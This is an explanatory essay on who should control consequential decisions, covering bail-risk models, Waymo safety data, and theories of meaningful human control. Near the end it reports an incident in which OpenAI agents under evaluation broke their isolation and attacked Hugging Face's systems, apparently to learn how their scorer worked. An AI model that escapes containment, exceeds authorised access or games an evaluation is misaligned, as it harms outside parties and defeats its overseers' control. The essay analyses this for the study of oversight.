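*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known attempt to measure what judges could gain from a rule. The study covered about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, whom judges had to release or detain before trial. Its model used the charge, criminal record and age to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, the risk of failing to appear was the only legal basis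 for the decision in the city's non-felony cases. Judges released almost half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released missed court.

Comparing the model with the judges is hard because outcomes are visible only for people who received one of the decisions, in this case release. This problem is called selective labels. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. A judge may have jailed him because of something missing from the records, such as a threat he made at the hearing. Released defendants with the same record would then be a poor guide to what he would have done. The benefit office has the same problem with tenants it refuses who never appeal.

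Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using differences between judges. New York courts assign cases more or less at random within a courthouse, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to select some of them for jail, riskiest first, until missed court dates fell as far as they had under the strict judges. They knew how everyone left free had behaved, because lenient judges had in fact released them. Using the model, the same reduction required jailing only 48.2 per cent as many additional people as the strict judges had jailed.

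The researchers could only give a range for a rule that reranked every defendant in the city. If the rule jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, it would cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent, assuming jailed defendants resembled released ones with similar records. The cut would still be 14.4 per cent if every defendant whom the judges had jailed but the rule released failed to appear. Alternatively, the city could jail between 18.5 and 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. These gains are simulated, and some could be lost in practice if police, lawyers or judges changed their behaviour in response.

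A deeper objection is that the researchers chose the outcome used to judge the decisions. A judge may release a risky defendant because jail would make him lose his job or leave his children without a carer, and under the model that release is a mistake. The economist Ashesh Rambachan examined whether judges' own priorities could explain their decisions in the same New York data. Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that he found the decisions of at least 32 per cent of judges inconsistent with maximising expected utility, which roughly means that no stable way of trading off the risks explained them. But he concluded that automating the decisions would not necessarily produce better outcomes.

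Defenders of the view reply that people can improve a bad measure, for example by adding the harm of detention to the model's objective and seeing how the ranking changes. A judge has priorities too, and a defendant can't inspect them. This is a good argument for preferring a written objective to a judge's hidden preferences, but a written objective can still exclude the best solution. At the forum recorded by the National Academies, Ito complained that people use risk scores in criminal justice to find what correlates with crime and neglect what causes it. For example, a defendant who misses court because he forgot the date needs a reminder more than an accurate score.

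### Driving

People agree more readily about crashes than about bail, so driving is the view's most favourable case. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, has the most evidence. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's researchers sorted crashes into eleven groups and compared them with human rates based on police reports and state mileage data. Compared with the human benchmark, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent rarer, those with pedestrians were 92 per cent rarer, and those with cyclists were 82 per cent rarer.

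Quartz (2026) reported newer figures for more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar difference in insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern safety aids, so most of the difference can't come from comparing new taxis with old cars.

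All these results depend heavily on a company that profits from them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, published an outside check in July 2026. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. In those years companies had to report even a scratched bumper to the federal regulator, while people often didn't report much more serious crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each crash description and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 Waymo crashes.

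| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin rate is based on two crashes, so it means very little. The difference in San Francisco may be modest because drivers or police there record fewer minor collisions. Over half of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower than the human rate. The mix of cities does not explain the overall result, because weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives a reduction of about 67 per cent.

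The evidence is stronger for some types of crash than for others. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the margin of error for that figure just includes no difference. There were three bicycle crashes, too few for Teoh and colleagues to tell whether Waymo was safer or more dangerous for cyclists than a human driver.

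The injury figures need correcting because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied this effect across all companies that report driverless crashes in the United States. Crashes involving automated cars were less likely to injure someone than crashes involving human drivers, and Jang estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of that difference. Having no passenger to injure is a real benefit, but that part of the difference isn't evidence of better driving.

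Outside researchers also depend on the companies for information. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and writes the crash descriptions itself. Jang had a language model classify such descriptions. Separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them. The companies' wording seems to have influenced the model. Human readers may be less influenced by it, but they can't recover facts that a company has left out.

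Biased descriptions seem unlikely to account for the whole result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. For the true count to be that high, Teoh and colleagues would have had to misjudge about 139, or 45 per cent, of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they set aside as too minor. So many errors are especially unlikely because they counted every crash with an airbag deployment as reportable. The finding that Waymo crashes less often where it operates is therefore fairly secure. It doesn't extend to other companies, most of which release too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a rate, or to snowy roads, where Waymo's safety hasn't yet been shown.

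### From safer cars to a duty not to drive

Robert Sparrow, whose objection to autonomous weapons concerned disrespect, reaches a very different conclusion about cars. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that safer machines would make human driving wrong. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to impose risks on others who haven't consented is much weaker.
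2. Once driverless cars endanger others less than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel adds a risk that she could have avoided.
3. We already forbid drunk driving because it imposes avoidable risks of this kind.
4. The law should therefore forbid human driving too.

The same reasoning rules out selling driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. Sparrow and Howard expect that lawsuits will then push the law towards a ban on human driving. An injured pedestrian could argue that the driver was negligent in switching off a safer system, or that the manufacturer was negligent in fitting a steering wheel. Sparrow and Howard think a ban would probably start with new cars, since people keep their cars for about a decade.

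"Safer than human drivers" could mean safer than the average, safer than most drivers, or safer than the best one. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a machine could beat the average while being worse than most drivers. A careful driver who switched to it would become more dangerous, and it would be unfair to compare her to a drunk driver for continuing to drive herself. Sparrow and Howard accept that a Kantian, who will not trade one person's safety for another's, might wait until machines beat most drivers or even the best one. They think governments should act once machines beat the average, because more people would die if they waited, and they expect engineers to close the gap quickly.

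The analogy with drunk driving also proves too much, because it would count against driving without a speed limiter, which most countries allow even though limiters would save lives. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers resent a limiter because it takes something away, whereas automation frees them from a chore. This may explain why a ban on human driving would be popular, but it doesn't show that the smaller, familiar risk is permissible. A more modest conclusion is easier to defend. A person's claim to impose the extra risk gets weaker as the difference in safety grows and as her need to drive herself shrinks. Someone who lives where no driverless car operates still has a strong claim.

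More driving could also offset some of the gain. If cars crash 68 per cent less often per mile, total mileage would have to roughly triple before crashes returned to their old number. Sparrow and Howard cite a far smaller increase, with an upper estimate of 14 per cent, from people who can't easily drive now, though they expect other changes in travel to add to it.

### Rare disasters and repeated mistakes

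A system can have an excellent average record and still occasionally do something terrible. In the IIHS comparison, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A machine as deadly as a human driver would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in those years is therefore almost no evidence of how deadly its cars are. A company would need around 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars were less deadly than human drivers.

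Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that data over millions of miles should count for more than a viral video. He is right about estimating crash rates, but a single crash can expose a defect that is hidden in the overall rate. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless service that month and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its reports to the federal regulator.

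When many machines run the same software, they can all make the same mistake. Sparrow and Howard point out that self-driving cars with the same software effectively have one driver. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after its robotaxis could not handle floods, as noted in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), which suggests how one weakness can affect a whole fleet. In the benefit office, a caseworker who misreads the payslips of self-employed tenants harms only the people whose files she handles, but software with the same fault refuses every such tenant in the city, and refuses them again if they reapply.

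People who hold this view answer that shared mistakes are easier to find and correct. An engineer can repair the payslip fault for everyone in a day, while a manager would have to retrain each caseworker. This is often true, but only if someone notices the fault and the office can undo the harm. Twenty identical mistakes add as much to the error rate as twenty scattered ones, but they may all fall on one small group. A fair comparison of results therefore has to include who bears the errors as well as how many there are.

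Others object that the human record is too low a standard. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes that complaint about the IIHS result, and Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a system "safe". The human benchmark in their study includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. For someone choosing today between a taxi driver and a machine, the actual human record is the right comparison. A regulator has more options, including lower speed limits and better crossings, and should compare the machine with those too.

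### When the view calls for less autonomy

This view values control for its results, so its holders should take autonomy away from a machine when it gets worse results than people would. A driverless car that does well in dry Phoenix should not drive in snow until tests in snow support it. If an office's software makes more mistakes than caseworkers do with self-employed claimants, the office should return those claims to caseworkers, even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. Where one failure could kill many people, a good average over a short period isn't enough. A company that withholds its mileage or its failures gives people no reason to trust its claim that its machine decides better.

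The view also depends on having an outcome that someone can check. A court learns whether a released defendant appeared, but a judgement like the one about the tenant's late report can't be checked that way, because two sensible people can know all the facts and still disagree. For such decisions, the view doesn't identify who should decide, and the case for a machine has to rest on something else, such as speed or consistency. No state appears to have published a comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers that would meet the standard the IIHS study set for taxis.

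## The view that machines may act under meaningful human control

People who hold a third view would let a machine take even a serious decision on its own, provided that the system responds to human reasons and that people can answer for what it does. On this view, the benefit office could let its software decide the claim of the tenant who reported her income three weeks late, without anyone approving the letter. But the software would have to treat a daughter's stay in hospital differently from forgetfulness, as the people who wrote the "good reason" rule intended. Someone at the office would also have to know how reliably the software does this and accept that tenants may blame her when it fails.

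On this view, the "approve" button matters little. A caseworker with four minutes per file is in the loop, but she may have less control than an official who spent six months testing the software and can withdraw it. High machine autonomy and strong human control can therefore go together. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also holds this, treating them as separate dimensions.

### From a slogan to a theory

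Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Campaigners used it to demand that people, not computers, stay in control of decisions to kill and so remain morally responsible for them. The word "meaningful" excluded token control, such as an operator pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, but how much more it required was unclear. The United States complained that the term was subjective and ambiguous, and Liu and Xu report that it still has no generally accepted definition.

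In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory. Asaro had argued that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought commanders kept enough control if they followed NATO's targeting procedures when deploying a weapon, even if no operator took part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can control an event from a distance, but doubted that existing procedures ensure this, because a general can follow every step and still misunderstand the weapon.

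One account of meaningful human control comes from the debate about free will. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked how a person can be morally responsible for an action that has causes like any other event. They answered that she needs "guidance control", which has two parts. The first is that the process that leads her to act must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of situations she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees an injured stranger from his window may know that he ought to help and still be unable to go out. He is excused because his phobia makes the process unresponsive to reasons.

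The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her choices affect the world and that others may react to her because of them. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but those reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance, so she is still responsible for the outcome.

Fischer and Ravizza's account concerns a single person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by counting machines as part of the process through which people act. If an office decides claims through software, the software is part of how the office decides, and we can ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and whether anybody owns it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their versions of these two requirements tracking and tracing.

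### Tracking

A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a reason *R* calls for a certain behaviour *B*. The system tracks *R* if two statements are true of it:

1. If *R* applied, the system would do *B*.
2. If *R* did not apply, the system would not do *B*.

Both statements cover situations that have not occurred, so a good record does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefit office's software might learn to excuse late reports that arrive with an attachment, because tenants with good reasons usually enclose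 a hospital letter. It could have a very low error rate and still fail to excuse a mother who explained a hospital stay in her own words and enclosed nothing.

The reasons a system tracks must be human, but they needn't be its operator's. A car that won't exceed the speed limit tracks the legislature's reasons even when its driver wants to go faster. Reasons also differ in their distance from the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains this using a distinction from earlier work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Proximal reasons are close to a particular act, like the intention to brake now, while distal reasons are broader and more remote, like the plan to get home safely or a norm of confidentiality. A car can brake, merge and yield exactly as the situation requires and still fail to track its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than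 quickly.

Engineers can achieve some of this outside the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car that handles cyclists badly can still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane so that it never meets them.

### Tracing

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold her to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it hits someone, but we trace his responsibility back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive.

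One person has to meet both demands because otherwise knowledge and responsibility can fall to different people. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they have had too little training. As a result, nobody who could foresee a disaster considers it their job to prevent it. A law that makes commanders liable would not solve this problem, because they still wouldn't understand how the weapon works. Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as identify someone to answer for it afterwards, so training and licensing count as parts of control.

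### Four properties for designers

Engineers can do little with the instruction to "track human reasons". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes four properties that a design team can work on. One of its two examples is a hiring system that scores recorded interviews from the applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the software calculated a score. The right column of the table applies each property to that employer.

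| Property | Requirement | For the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | People state where the system can work and where it ought to, and the system stays within those limits | Decide with applicants' interests in view whether software may judge faces at all |
| Compatible representations | People and software have compatible models of the task and of each other's limits | Check that "competence" means the same to applicants, managers and the software |
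| Ability and authority | People can influence the system enough to carry their responsibility for it | Have managers assess candidates themselves instead of signing off a list |
| Explicit links | Each effect of the system leads back to identifiable human decisions, made by people aware of their responsibility | Record who set the pass mark and who chose the training data |

The third property includes an ordering, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt from earlier research on human-machine systems:

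ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A person's authority should not exceed her ability to use it, and her responsibility should not exceed her authority. The hurried caseworker has full authority to overturn the software's recommendation but little ability to tell when she should. If the office blames her for wrongful refusals, it holds her responsible for mistakes she had little ability to catch.

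The original 2018 theory required only that a suitable person exist. The fourth property also requires that an outsider be able to identify that person from the records, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the original theory.

### Passing a cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 experts on automated vehicles with an ordinary traffic problem. A passenger will reach an important meeting on time if the car keeps its speed, but the car catches up with a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the empty opposite lane, and no legal passing place is in sight.

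The passenger has a reason to pass the cyclist. The cyclist may want the car to stop following her, but she also wants it to leave plenty of room. The authority that painted the lines has a reason to keep the car in its lane. The experts consistently put safety first, and they were more flexible about the traffic rule when obeying it strictly would defeat the values behind it.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a simulation of a similar case. The simulation scored the car's behaviour against the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. With an ordinary controller, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds, while its scores for the driver and cyclist fell. When the software could make a new plan, the car followed the cyclist for 11 seconds, then overtook and arrived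 after 18 seconds. The policymaker's score fell while the car was in the wrong lane. The simulation shows the conflict, but somebody still had to choose how far one person's score may fall for the sake of another's.

A car can track the relevant reasons, which is one condition of meaningful human control, and still fail the other, which requires that its behaviour can be traced to someone who both knows what it does and accepts responsibility for it. For example, a car's learned software might give a wobbling child on a bicycle more room than a steady adult, wait when the road is wet, and cross double lines only when the road ahead is clear. The carmaker bought the software from a supplier whose engineers know that it sometimes crosses double lines but think the carmaker is responsible for checking that. The carmaker's head of safety accepts responsibility for every car but believes that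 none of them ever crosses double lines.

A second car passes every cyclist at a distance of one metre because its sensors can't tell a child from an adult or a wet road from a dry one. Its chief engineer knows this, has put it in writing and accepts that she will have to answer for any injury. She would like the car to give children more room, but it can't. The car therefore meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. An injured child's parents would know whom to blame, which has some value, but the first car would probably have passed the child safely.

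Researchers can test tracking directly by changing a reason and watching whether the behaviour changes. *CARE-Drive* (2026) does this for vision-language models, AI models that process images and text together. It adds human reasons to the model's instructions for the cyclist problem and examines how they affect the choice between following and overtaking. But a model that responds to a reason in its instructions may still fail to detect the same reason on the road.

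### What drivers do and what they feel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure control from the driver's perspective. They put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way road, and the drivers could only steer. Each completed one manual run and eight automated ones. On every automated run, the car failed, without warning, to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision unless the driver intervened.

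The experiment compared two ways for a driver and automation to share steering. Under haptic shared control, both steered at the same time, and the driver felt the automation's pull on the wheel. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to take over, and it gradually resumed after she let go. Drivers using shared control reacted faster to the failure, steered less sharply at the peak and had a longer margin before a collision. They also seemed to feel more in control, though that comparison was exploratory.

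George and colleagues had also predicted fifteen links between what drivers did and how they rated the experience, but only one held. The more drivers and the automation conflicted over steering, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control.

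The car followed a prerecorded path that took no account of the driver's intentions, so drivers could feel that it was tracking their reasons when it wasn't. The study included only 24 people recruited around one university, so it cannot establish how drivers in general respond, and George and colleagues offer it mainly as a trial of their method. It is still a good reason to distrust a manufacturer or a benefit office that tries to prove human control by asking its operators whether they feel in control.

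### AI agents and the Hugging Face incident

Approving every step is even less practical with AI agents than in a benefit office. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions, such as sending messages or running programs. Baum and colleagues describe one that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she looks only at monthly patterns, she will learn too late that the agent has told a journalist about unpublished work.

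Their solution is to move most of the control to before and after the action. Beforehand, the research leader sets out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. A human secretary would pick up many of the distal reasons from training and conversation, but an agent may not, so the research leader has to spell them out. Singapore's governance framework, as quoted in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), similarly asks organisations to require approval at selected points, including before irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually.

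These ideas faced a severe test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers. A *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

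Tracking clearly failed, because OpenAI ran the evaluation to learn what its models could do, and any sensible version of that purpose excludes breaking into another company. The agents adjusted their behaviour to what might affect the score, but not to the harm that pursuing a better score would do to an outsider. They resembled the classifier that responded to snow, although that classifier's errors only mislabelled photographs and harmed nobody. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the agents may have tracked a proximal reason, to do well on the task, while missing the distal reasons for setting the task.

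Whether tracing was satisfied depends on how strictly one reads the requirement. OpenAI's staff had chosen to run the evaluation, and the company identified its agents and published an account, so the public knows who is accountable. METR could later count the messages, so the evidence existed and someone was arguably "in a position to understand" what was happening. But OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it ended. During that week, its staff had the authority to stop the agents but didn't know they needed to. By the ordering of ability and authority, control had failed, even though responsibility was easy to assign later.

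Written limits alone would not have been enough. Baum and colleagues list four points at which their kind of oversight can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The plan called for isolated agents, but they communicated anyway (a compliance failure), and OpenAI found out late (an inspection failure). A person who relies on rules set in advance still needs a way to learn quickly that the agent has broken them.

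### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues had argued for a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They worked at Hugging Face, the company that the agents later attacked. They rank AI systems by how much the model determines what the program does. At the bottom, the model only produces an output. Higher up, it chooses which tools to use and when to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code without limits that people have set in advance.

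Mitchell and colleagues argue that each step up the scale of machine autonomy takes some control away from people, and with it a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. A false statement in a chat misleads one reader, but an agent that acts on the same falsehood may delete files or send money. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other sources. They conclude that the risks of full autonomy outweigh its benefits, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

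Supporters of meaningful human control can accept much of this. If nobody has set limits, it is hard to see how an agent could reliably track anyone's distal reasons. But supporters disagree with Mitchell and colleagues about whether more autonomy must always mean less control. An agent that may do anything inside a sealed simulation has great freedom but can do little harm, while a much simpler program connected to a bank account may need closer supervision.

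The Hugging Face incident supports Mitchell and colleagues' fear that harm grows as people give up control. But a ban at the top of the scale, on agents without limits, might not have covered OpenAI's agents, because they were supposedly isolated and so had nominal limits. A useful ban would have to depend on whether limits hold under pressure, which again requires testing for tracking.

### Whose reasons, and how much control

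The theory does not determine whose reasons count when they conflict, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. They suggest that cars should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions, but not a driver's private interpretation of either. For other systems, designers must first identify which people and reasons are relevant, but that is often what is in dispute.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account by separating normative from motivating reasons, and Suryana and colleagues follow him. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, while a normative reason is one that justifies an action. If only motivating reasons matter, a system can be under control while serving a wicked purpose. If only normative reasons matter, a system could count as under human control while doing the right thing against the wishes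 of everyone involved, which would seem odd.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the first of these consequences. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control and that the commander is guilty. On their account, control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. This reply is coherent, but it makes meaningful human control a weaker assurance. For example, a minister could keep the benefit office's software under excellent control and use it to save money by wrongly refusing tenants.

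Both conditions also come in degrees. Almost every system responds to some reasons and ignores others, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that it must respond sufficiently for its context. A care robot, for example, should respond more to signs of distress than a shop robot should. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that keeping a system within its moral limits is "not a binary check". Defenders can reply that the law manages with standards such as "reasonable care", which courts and regulators make precise over time. A regulator could list the changes a car must respond to, such as a child in place of an adult, and set a pass rate for each. That would work fairly well for cyclists but would be much harder for "good reason", because people disagree about which changes ought to matter.

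Critics also suspect that the word "meaningful" is vague enough to justify almost anything. Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, combines the control that armed forces exercise through planning and operations with the control that engineers exercise through design. He argues that "full" autonomy in weapons becomes unproblematic when control is understood this way. Asaro would probably take that conclusion as proof that the concept has lost its purpose, because it could permit a weapon to choose its victims without a person deciding on each attack.

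Defenders can point out that the two conditions exclude the operator who presses a button by reflex, the programmers and commanders who each rely on the other, and the employer who can't explain his own hiring scores. The phrase "in a position to understand" is the weakest point, because it covers a manager who could have read the test report but never opened it. The benefit office could fix this by naming an official before the software goes live, giving her time to test it on cases like the late report, and letting her refuse to release it.

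## The view that institutions, not individual overseers, must hold control

An official who can refuse to release the benefit office's software still works for managers who chose the supplier, promised the council savings and will decide on her next promotion. A fourth group of writers therefore thinks that asking whether a person or a machine decides hides the more important questions of which people and organisations set the software's goals, who profits from it and who can stop it. A council that wants to cut its housing budget can use strict caseworkers or a strict program, and tenants lose their rent money in both cases.

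On this view, control belongs with bodies that can make the office justify its software, hear complaints about it and withdraw it. Legislatures, courts, regulators and trade unions can all do this. Human oversight of individual decisions may still help, but nobody should count on it to make a bad system acceptable. The view draws on sociologists who study how people and machines act together, and on political theorists concerned with who rules.

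### Who flies the aeroplane

In *Technik in Aktion* ("Technology in action"), the German sociologist Werner Rammert (2003) calls flying an aircraft distributed action, because it comes about only through many contributions together. A program steers for long stretches, a co-pilot enters coordinates, controllers on the ground correct the altitude, and the airline has chosen the route. Other people laid out the air corridors and trained the crew years earlier. Rammert gives this account in reply to the usual view that the pilot flies the aircraft while the machine merely functions.

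Rammert criticises actor-network theory, the school around Bruno Latour that describes people and things in the same terms, for losing sight of how they differ. His own scale of technical activity has five levels. A hand drill is passive, and a power drill is active because it turns by itself. A drill that senses harder concrete and switches to hammering is reactive. A tunnelling machine that keeps adjusting its path through the rock is interactive. A transactive system would also reconsider its ends and means, which only human teams did in 2003.

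Rammert concludes that designers should ask how to distribute activities among people, machines and programs for a given purpose, instead of asking "human or machine?" He thinks engineers who try to automate away every human error are as blind as critics who want people to have as many chances to intervene as possible. Hardly anyone, for example, would want to fly in an aeroplane with an emergency-landing brake, even though it would give people another way to intervene.

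This account describes how work is divided but not who has more power, such as the airline's power to cancel a flight, which the autopilot lacks. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), by the sociologist Cordula Kropp and the child psychiatrist Tobias Renner, partly fills this gap. They discuss the case of a boy they call Noah, which they condensed from two research projects on sensors in psychotherapy.

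Noah learned to wash his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over five years the habit became a compulsion that came to dominate life at home. His therapists now offer him a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and gently signals when his stress rises, so he can use his coping techniques before the urge takes over. His mother hopes for a calmer home, while his father fears that Noah will come to depend on a device that nobody has fully validated.

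Kropp and Renner use the term "co-agency" for what Noah, the therapists and the wristband do together. The device could help him regain control of his behaviour. It could also interrupt him during sport, when a racing heart is normal, or teach the family to avoid every situation that sets it off, which would make his anxiety worse. None of the people involved can see the whole arrangement. The therapists don't know how the sensor data are processed, the technicians don't know Noah, and nobody can be sure that a company that later sold the wristband would protect his data as strictly as a research hospital does.

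As a result, they warn, therapists, technicians and parents may each assume that somebody else is responsible. But they also point out that introducing an AI system is always authorised by particular people, never by the system itself. With the wristband, the decisive act is the clinic's choice to build it into treatment, perhaps because there are too few therapists. A review that examined only whether Noah responded properly to the signal would miss that choice.

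### From runaway technology to algocracy

The political theorist Langdon Winner asked in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) why people so often feel that technology is out of control. Part of his answer was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. A large technical organisation may look for a mission that fits its equipment, encourage the needs it serves and influence the politicians meant to regulate it. In the benefit office, managers who have paid for fraud-detection software may come to see detecting fraud as the purpose of housing benefit.

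Rammert cites Winner's book as an example of theories that grant technology too much autonomy from the start and so make it look like fate. The criticism is fair of some writers in that tradition, but reverse adaptation is something organisations do when they adapt their goals to their tools. It doesn't require a machine with a will of its own, and the organisation can in principle change its goals back.

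The legal philosopher John Danaher applied a related worry to public decisions. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), defines algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. He means the word neutrally. The threat is that people may end up under the rule of systems that they can neither understand nor take part in:

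1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher separates this from the more familiar complaint that governments collect data in secret. A state could get everyone's consent to use their data and still decide by a method that no citizen can follow. He compares the problem to rule by experts, which the philosopher David Estlund calls epistocracy. Even if experts would reach better results, people can object to being ruled by decisions that nobody can explain to them.

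Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse that stores goods wherever shelf space is free. Nobody could keep track of the shelves without software, so workers follow routes it plots to find each item. They know the system's purpose is efficiency, but Danaher argues that such a general grasp isn't enough when a state uses force. A taxpayer who faces an audit should be able to examine the factors that led to it, not just hear that the program is good at finding tax evaders.

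Better design could make systems easier to follow, but Danaher expects three obstacles. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret, even the makers of programs that learn from data often can't explain them, and each program runs on top of many others. He also considers the objection that the people who design the software are the real rulers. He answers that rule by a technical elite would be no more legitimate than algocracy.

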